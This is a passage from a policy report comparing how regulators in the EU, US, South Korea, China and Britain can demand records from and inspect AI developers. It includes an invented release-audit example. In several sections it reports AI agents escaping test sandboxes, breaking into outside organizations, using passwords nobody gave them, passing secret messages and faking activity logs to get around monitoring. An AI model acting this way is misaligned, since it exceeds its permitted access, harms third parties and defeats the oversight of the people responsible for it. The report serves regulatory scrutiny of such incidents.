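Under Article 75a, the AI Office can ask the developer for information about the office agent itself, either by simple request or by formal decision. The developer may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The AI Office can also order the developer to explain how the agent works and to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance.

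Officials may inspect remotely or on site. Under the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, they may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- read books, data and other relevant material, in whatever form the company stores them, and take copies;
- ask staff to explain facts or documents, orally or in writing, and record the answers;
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires.

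In the example, officials might seal a server room overnight so that nobody can alter the agent's logs before a technician copies them. They could ask the product manager why the agent could open shared files by default, and compare the answer with the written record of that design decision.

The AI Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it formally opens an investigation into a system. It may use its powers before opening one, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and must inform the national authority before the inspection. The article doesn't set a notice period for the company.

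If the company obstructs the visit, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for this, which the AI Office can also seek as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its enforcement work from a company that has broken the rules.

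Officials also need a rule to enforce. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, but according to Christoph, the amendment was to delay the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until as late as December 2027. An office agent may not count as high-risk. Officials could therefore have the right to enter the developer's office but find that few of the Act's rules for systems apply to what they see there.

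### The gap in the power of entry

Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to enter premises. An official who doubts how a developer tests its models can request records and test the model, but can't enter the laboratory to inspect the test machines. Article 75a doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only AI systems, not models, and only premises in the EU.

Suppose the Californian developer has a sales and legal office in Dublin. Officials may enter it to inspect the agent, but the engineers who trained the model and the machines they used are in California. The right to read data in any form might let officials ask the Dublin staff to open files stored on American servers, but the article doesn't settle this. A company could prepare for such requests by giving its European staff very little access. The same officials could enter the headquarters of a French developer such as Mistral AI, so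 the power of entry affects European companies most.

This gap matters less than it would for a drug factory, because most of the evidence about a model is digital. A tester with an employee's level of access to the hosting infrastructure may learn more than an inspector visiting the data centre. But an inspector on site could check whether a supposedly isolated test machine is connected to the internet, see how well the company guards its weights, or speak to an engineer the company had not selected. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, but the Act's express power to question them is in the article on systems, so officials investigating a model may have to rely more on volunteers, including people who use the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool.

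The Commission could also learn from the FDA, which can stop sales of devices from a site that turns inspectors away. An AI developer that refuses access to its model risks a fine, but the Commission must decide separately, under Article 93, to restrict sales. If access to the EU market depended automatically on cooperation, the Commission might persuade an American developer to admit inspectors in California even though they would have no legal right to enter.

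### The first requests

Before August 2026, officials relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Commission first used its new powers three weeks after they took effect. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information.

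Euractiv's account of the same requests suggests that most companies got questions only about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the outlet that some developers of the most advanced models had also received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

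This resembles a routine inspection more than an investigation, since the Commission asked many companies at once. Before the powers took effect, Christoph had similarly recommended sending requests to every company that had signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties, so that gaps would show up before they became accepted practice.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about their models' break-ins because the AI Office judged the documents both companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites a report by Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc recounts.

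The European Commission said the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests to the leading developers included a question about whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. This is a good inspection question because a developer can't answer it properly without describing its test setup, which officials can compare with the logs.

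Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, but four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced that it was evaluating either company or requiring measures from it. The Commission's enforcement of the EU's law on online platforms offers some guide to what may follow. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's duties took effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

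### The dispute over research

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to the break-ins, because both happened during testing. The same question could arise for other developers, such as Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

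Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act, would exclude models from the definition of a general-purpose model while they are used only for research, development and prototyping and have not yet reached the market, according to the passage quoted by gdpr.blog.hu (2024), a Hungarian data protection blog.

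As the developers read the law, a model still being tested isn't yet a general-purpose model, so nobody owes any duties for it and the Commission has nothing to enforce. Lawmakers had a reason to exempt such models, because applying the full rules to every experimental model would force researchers to document thousands of versions that nobody outside the company will ever use.

The Commission's argument, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. If everything before release fell outside the Act, the word "development" would have little effect. Euractiv also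 reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. That is hard to reconcile with a claim that the Act doesn't apply, though a careful company might notify just to be safe.

The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An unplanned escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though the models attacked real organizations over the internet.

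The Commission's case depends largely on facts that only the developers' records can establish. If a model was already on sale in the EU when it broke out, its developer can hardly call it a prototype. If the developer released it weeks later, the duties applied from that date, and recital 97 expressly preserves them. Officials could then ask how the developer's risk assessment dealt with the break-in. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that never leaves the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that is hard to reconcile with recital 97 if the developer is still using the model only for research.

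A company could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct from before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers took effect. Both companies disclosed their break-ins in July, but developers' duties had applied since August 2025.

An official can reduce these risks by asking about a model that is clearly on the market. A developer probably uses the same test environments and staff for released and experimental models, so asking how it contains the released ones should produce much of the same evidence. A developer that refused to answer would find it much harder to rely on the research exemption.

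*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports Virkkunen's view that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents. That may be true for agents that escape from a product on sale. But when a developer keeps a model for its own use, which may be more capable than anything it sells, the Commission may have to wait until the developer releases it before it can act.

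## Powers over AI developers in the United States and other countries

American officials can force an AI developer to hand over records and answer questions under oath. They usually do so after something has gone wrong, and mostly under consumer protection laws that Congress and the states wrote long before foundation models existed. No American agency inspects AI developers the way the FDA inspects the makers of infusion pumps, and EU inspectors can't enter a laboratory in California.

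### The FTC's civil investigative demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. To investigate a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, before any lawsuit. Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) lets the agency require documents, physical objects, written reports, written answers and sworn testimony. Documents include electronic files, so a demand can cover the logs of a test run.

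The FTC can send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may hold something relevant to a possible violation. That includes companies it doesn't suspect of anything, such as the cloud company that hosted the test machines. Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, and a commissioner must sign it.

If the FTC investigated the developer of the office agent that uses passwords nobody gave it, its lawyers could ask for much the same records as the official in Brussels, including the tests, the logs and the approval of the release. They would also want the advertising, because a deception case requires a misleading claim or omission. If the developer's website promised that the agent never acts without permission, and internal tests showed it acting without permission in one task out of fifty, the FTC would have most of the evidence it needed to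 prove deception.

A company that finds a demand too broad must first discuss it with FTC staff. It might, for example, offer six months of logs instead of three years. If they can't agree, the company can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand within 20 days of service or before the compliance deadline, whichever comes first. The commissioners usually deny these petitions, which ask them to overrule their own agency.

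The FTC can't itself punish a company for refusing to comply. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then defies the court. A developer with good lawyers and something to hide could use this process to delay compliance by months.

The FTC can also study a whole industry by ordering companies to file reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to learn about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven chatbot companies, asking, among other things, how they limit harm to children. These orders are more like routine inspections than investigative demands are, but the companies write the reports in response to the orders.

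### The 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC started its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and papers on privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It also planned to send demands to other AI organizations.

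The FTC had earlier demanded that OpenAI hand over every advertisement or public statement about what its products can do, and every disclosure of their risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm. In the 2026 demands, the FTC again asked for marketing materials, along with records of incidents that happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the first reports carried no statement from Anthropic. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received such demands, though the agency wouldn't name them. Anthropic, which had just filed to sell shares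 to the public, told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

Anthropic also warned investors that it expected the government to keep giving it disproportionate scrutiny. Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. They may do so, but the evidence is thin as long as nobody outside the agency knows who else has to testify. The worry has some basis, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a new group that gives AI companies orders about safety incidents. An inspectorate that chose companies by a published measure of risk, as the FDA does, would be easier to defend against accusations of singling out one company.

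The FTC can act against a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A developer that runs careless tests, but has promised nothing about them and has hurt no consumer, may not have broken the law. An FTC demand also doesn't let staff walk through the developer's laboratory or run their own tests on the model.

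The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can get an order, often through a settlement and often lasting 20 years. These orders commonly require a company to keep certain records, produce them on request and let staff interview employees. Orders on privacy or data security often add regular assessments by an outsider. If the inquiry ended in such an order, the FTC would have something like a standing right to inspect Anthropic or OpenAI, though only on the subjects in the order.

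### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws and have similar powers to investigate. In June 2026, before the break-ins, a coalition of 42 of them was behind a subpoena to OpenAI that covered its advertising, use of data and treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

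After the Hugging Face break-in, states moved within weeks from asking OpenAI for information to demanding it by subpoena. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which fifteen states asked the company for answers. Alabama, one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The subpoena ordered OpenAI to appear with the documents and defined "OpenAI" to include its parent companies, subsidiaries, board members and employees, so that the company couldn't answer for one legal entity and leave out the records of another.

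California has gone furthest, with Attorney General Rob Bonta serving a subpoena on 30 September and suing OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

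If those figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents by asking questions as the company had announced itself. This is some of the best evidence so far that powers to investigate AI developers produce information that disclosure doesn't. However, the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. OpenAI may also have volunteered some of the information.

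OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

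California is asking for small penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but the court could instead count, for instance, the number of people a claim misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The order it seeks, which would force OpenAI to change how it tests, probably matters more than the money.

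### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model they release. If they omit trade secrets from either document, they must keep the full version for five years.

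Large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty covers models that a company never sells, which EU law may not cover. Developers file the summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 doesn't let officials come and read the assessments that the companies have summarized.

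The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

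SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days, and many people expected that to cover the attack on Hugging Face. A Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. The Act's definition has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
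- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the rest to the exclusion for safety evaluations, since OpenAI was running one when the models escaped. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives a similar reading of the law.

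The exclusion may not cover this episode, because it applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deception to get around monitoring. An official could make this argument, but would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Cal OES evidently either did not think the episode qualified or did not want to make the case.

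Without a right to inspect, the state can do little to check whether companies report what they should. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If a developer misjudges or hides an incident, the state will probably find out only if the victim or an employee speaks up. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law.

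New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would align it more closely with California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department's examiners routinely inspect banks, so New York may have more relevant experience than most states, but the Act doesn't give the new office an express right to enter a developer's premises.

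Illinois has followed with SB 315, which *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes as one of the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The report describes an approach in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. California has developed the rules for developers more fully than the means of checking their claims. When officials there doubt a company's account, they have to rely on the attorney general's ordinary power to subpoena records, as Bonta did. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois also have subpoena powers.

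### Federal testing of models

The federal government tests some models, but only with the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does the testing under agreements with the companies. The first two agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, let it test new models before and after release. A developer that declined to sign, or gave the testers less than they wanted, would not break any law.

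A White House framework for reviewing powerful models before release is also voluntary. It stems from an order President Trump issued in June 2026, and officials finished it by 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that officials had shown the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. By then, more than 25 organizations on the political left and right had asked the White House to publish it.

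Little is therefore known about what taking part in the framework involves for a company, such as how much access reviewers get, how long a review takes or what happens if a model does badly. Secrecy about individual tests makes sense, but it's harder to justify for the procedure, because a small developer can't prepare for a review it hasn't read about and outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers followed the procedure.

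In October the Super Intelligence Force announced that every AI company must report incidents and fix them immediately. Curi calls this a mandate but cites no statute that authorizes it, and it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored it. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy the model and would be fined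 at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The ban on deployment resembles the FDA's rule on devices from a site that turns inspectors away. But the bill is about testing models rather than inspecting companies. It would give the department a great deal of material about a model and no express right to visit the laboratory or question staff. (A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent assessors instead.)

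### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the Ministry of Science and ICT require a company to submit materials if the ministry finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a complaint. The ministry can also send officials to the company's offices to examine its books and documents, and order it to stop or correct a violation. The duties include telling users that they are dealing with AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling accidents.

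Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, on whom the ministry can serve legal papers. The ministry would still be no more able to inspect the Californian developer's test machines than a regulator in Dublin is.

The highest fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), a negligible amount for a large developer. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year and said it would investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. It may therefore make little use of its power of entry before 2027.

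China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied since August 2023. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with official inspections. They must explain the source, size and type of their training data, how workers labeled it and how the algorithm works, and must provide technical and data support. Separate cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

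Services that could influence public opinion also have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in July 2024 that officials came to its office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time and wasn't told clearly why. This is a rare account of government inspectors examining a language model on a developer's premises.

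It is a poor precedent for safety inspections, because much of the officials' testing concerned whether the models would give politically acceptable answers. The measures also exclude models that a company researches and develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they might not cover a breakout during testing, as with the EU's AI Act. Officials can suspend the services of companies that refuse to correct violations.

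Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing groups, but no statute lets it demand access to a model. It tests models by agreement with developers, who can presumably limit the testing or stop cooperating. However, companies may show the institute more than they would show an agency that could punish them for what it found.

How much access testers need depends on what they want to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the models under audit. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive in a second test, where the auditors had to catch a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another. The models in that test were tiny, so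 the result may not apply to a foundation model. Still, it suggests that testers who depend on a developer's goodwill for access could be least effective when the developer is dishonest.

British officials have compulsory powers where personal data is involved. The Information Commissioner's Office can demand information from a company and issue an "assessment notice", which can require the company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes data. The office opened formal investigations into X and xAI over Grok in February 2026. Stolen passwords in shared files might well raise a data protection question, but these powers would be harder to use if an agent broke into a server with no personal data on it.

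### The powers compared

The table covers powers that officials can use on a developer without its consent. The EU's powers over models differ from those over systems, as set out earlier.

| Jurisdiction | Information requests | Logs | Model access | Entry | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding | On request; retention order for systems only | Yes, up to the weights | Systems only, within the EU | For models, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
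| United States (FTC) | Investigative demand, enforced by a court | Through a demand | No express power | No | Usually an order first; fines for breaking it |
| California | Attorney general's subpoena | Through a subpoena | No express power | None under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| New York (from January 2027) | Attorney general's subpoena | Through a subpoena | No express power | No express power under RAISE | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
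| South Korea | Binding, after a suspected breach or complaint | Through a request or visit | No express power | Yes | Up to 30 million won |
| China | Binding | Six months' retention of network logs | Technical support on demand | Inspections, including on site | Suspension of the service |
| United Kingdom | Binding for personal data | Where they bear on personal data | By agreement only | For data protection | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |

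## Examining an AI developer's quality system and documents

An official who can demand a developer's records still has to know which records the developer must keep. EU law sets different requirements for AI systems and the models they run on. It expressly requires a quality-management system only for "high-risk" systems, so an official examining a foundation model has to work from other documents.

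### Articles 17 and 18

Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality-management system. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists thirteen things the company must cover in writing, including design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and record-keeping. The company must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each. Article 18 requires it to keep these documents and the system's technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

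Neither duty applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, confirms the 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Even once the duties apply, most companies with a listed use will assess their own quality systems, and outside assessors will come in mainly for biometric identification, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. An inspecting official may therefore be the first outsider to read the documents.

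Article 17 would require the Californian developer of the office agent to have a quality system only if it sold the agent for a high-risk use. If a customer builds a hiring tool on the developer's model, the customer must have the quality system. The customer's assessment of the tool depends heavily on how complete the developer's documentation is, as Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*.

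The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, requires the customer and the model's supplier in such cases to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Officials can ask for this agreement too. If a customer turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

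### What the code of practice requires for models

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice contains the nearest equivalents to a quality system for the most capable models. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, but it can use different documents to show how it meets them.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk in all its models. The framework must define measurable "risk tiers", based mainly on what a model can do, and state which safeguards the company will apply at each tier. It must also explain when the company runs lighter tests during development and who is responsible for what. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. At least once a year, the company must review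 the framework and list any failures to follow it. An official should read this list early, because it is the company's own account of where its system failed.

The model report covers a single model, and the developer normally has to give it to the AI Office by the time it releases that model. The report justifies the decision to release, explains how the developer reached it, and sets out the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains the test results, the safeguards and their limitations, and any reports by outside evaluators. For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five random samples of the inputs and the model's outputs. These samples will show, for example, whether a test of "autonomous hacking" consists of quiz questions about hacking.

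Signatories must also keep more detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The AI Office has to ask for these records because signatories don't routinely send them.

### The two standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can be certified to it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard requires a company to assess the risks and effects of its AI, carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct what goes wrong, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. The company decides how much risk is acceptable.

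EN 18286 is the European standard for Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation means officials must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonized standard for the Act.

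The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ISO 9001 also counts what customers expect. The draft has clauses on design, testing, data, suppliers, changes to systems, incidents and "nonconformities" (failures to meet a requirement). BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a summary of the published version, lists much the same subjects.

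None of the draft's clause headings mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The omission is understandable in a product standard. The draft covers the people a system may affect when somebody uses it for its intended purpose or misuses it in a way the company could reasonably foresee. That works well for a hiring tool, but a foundation model has no single purpose, and its most dangerous abilities may be ones nobody intended or predicted. A company could follow either standard carefully without ever testing whether its model can break into a network. An official should therefore treat a certificate as evidence about how the company manages its work, and look to the framework and model report for evidence about the model.

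### Following one release from start to finish

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that a company can have good documents while its controls fail. The paper divides evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as organization charts, and procedural information, such as testing instructions, show what the company intends to do. Operational information, such as incident records and interviews, and technical information, such as logs and test results, show what it did.

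Tracing one release through all four kinds is usually quicker than starting with the first two, because an inspector can spend weeks reading policies without learning whether anyone follows them. The inspector should ask for a list of every model version the company has released, including minor updates and versions for its own staff, and choose one without the company's help. A version that the company released in a hurry, or that customers later complained about, will probably reveal more than the one with the best paperwork.

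The trace then runs as follows:

1. **Threshold.** Get the version of the framework that was in force on the day of the decision, and find the limit that applied.
2. **Test result.** Ask for the raw results, the settings and the exact version of the model that the testers used.
3. **Sign-off.** Find out who approved the release, which documents they had in front of them and whether anyone objected.
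4. **Safeguard.** Check that each safeguard the framework called for was working on the day of release.
5. **Later incident.** Compare what happened after release with what the model report predicted.
6. **Internal audit.** Ask whether the company's own auditors found the same problems, and what changed as a result.

Gomez and colleagues suggest checking the sign-off for releases that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern, and for cases where the framework stopped or substantially changed a release. If a company has made ten releases and the framework affected none of them, all ten models may have been safe, but the inspector should ask what result would have stopped a release.

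Officials can do most of this through written requests. When they examine a model, though, they may have to request meeting minutes and messages, whereas an FDA investigator would talk to the engineer.

### An invented example

The following invented trace concerns the developer of the office agent, whose framework limits how often a model may use passwords nobody gave it. A "build" is one saved version of the model.

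| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Framework, version 4 | If the model misuses passwords in more than 1 percent of tasks, the company will add a filter that blocks them |
| 2 April | Test report | Build 112 misuses passwords in 6 of 1,000 tasks (0.6 percent) |
| 9 April | Training record | Engineers train the model further so that it gives up less easily, which produces build 118 |
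| 14 April | Sign-off | The release committee cites the 0.6 percent result and approves release without the filter |
| 16 April | Release record | The company releases build 118 |
| 20 May | Incident report | A customer's agent finds a password in a shared file and opens the payroll system |
| 4 June | Second test report | Build 118 misuses passwords in 31 of 1,000 tasks (3.1 percent) |
| 30 June | Internal audit | Auditors find that staff don't always record which build they tested |

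The inspector compares the build numbers in the April test report and the sign-off and sees that the committee approved a model nobody had tested for password misuse. Neither document shows the problem on its own.

Staff can mistype a build number, so the inspector should also ask for each build's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. Gomez and colleagues recommend comparing the tested and released versions in this way. If the hashes differ, the inspector can ask who assessed the effect of the extra training. If the company replies that it considered the change minor, the inspector should ask for the rule that defines a minor change and for the other changes that staff have classed as minor under it.

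The April result was also weaker than the committee seems to have thought. With 6 misuses in 1,000 tasks, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 percent, so the test couldn't rule out that even build 112 was above the 1 percent limit. A better framework would state how certain the company has to be, for example by requiring the top of the interval to fall below the limit.

After the audit, the company could rerun the test on build 118 and add the filter. That would fix this release, but the same mistake could happen on the next one. The draft of EN 18286 uses the term "corrective action" only for action that removes the cause of a problem. The company could do that by programming its release software to reject any build whose hash doesn't match a test report. The inspector should then check whether the block was on for the next release and whether anyone overrode it.

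These records would establish that the company released an untested model above its own limit. To establish that anyone meant to hide this, the inspector would need more evidence, such as a message in which a committee member mentions the extra training before the vote.

### Internal audit in AI companies

The code of practice requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that they handle systemic risk adequately, but it doesn't specify who. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit departments like those of banks and listed companies, which report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check.

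In their proposal, auditors check three levels: whether tests of a model reflect what it can do, whether the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) would detect and contain a problem, and whether the right people make the decisions about release. Auditors learn most about the danger from auditing the model, but those findings go out of date quickly because people discover new ways around the model's safeguards. Auditing decisions is cheaper and the findings last longer, but the decisions can look sound while the technical controls fail, as at Equifax.

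Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can examine its secrets without sensitive material leaving the company. But outsiders may doubt that they are impartial, and an engineer who moves into audit shouldn't immediately check controls they helped design. Outside firms look more independent, but the company has to share more sensitive material with them. The proposal favors a permanent head of audit on the staff who brings in outside specialists when needed.

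Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to records, systems and staff. At an AI developer, this access carries a particular risk because a stolen copy of the weights could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues would therefore let general auditors read policies and minutes, while technical specialists examine weights and test logs in a "clean room" with no outside connection and no way to export data. OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, an outside testing group, is a partial precedent. OpenAI gave Apollo access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, but limited how long the access lasted and how much Apollo could look at. Auditors who can't get the evidence they need should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why, which can help an inspector decide what to request next.

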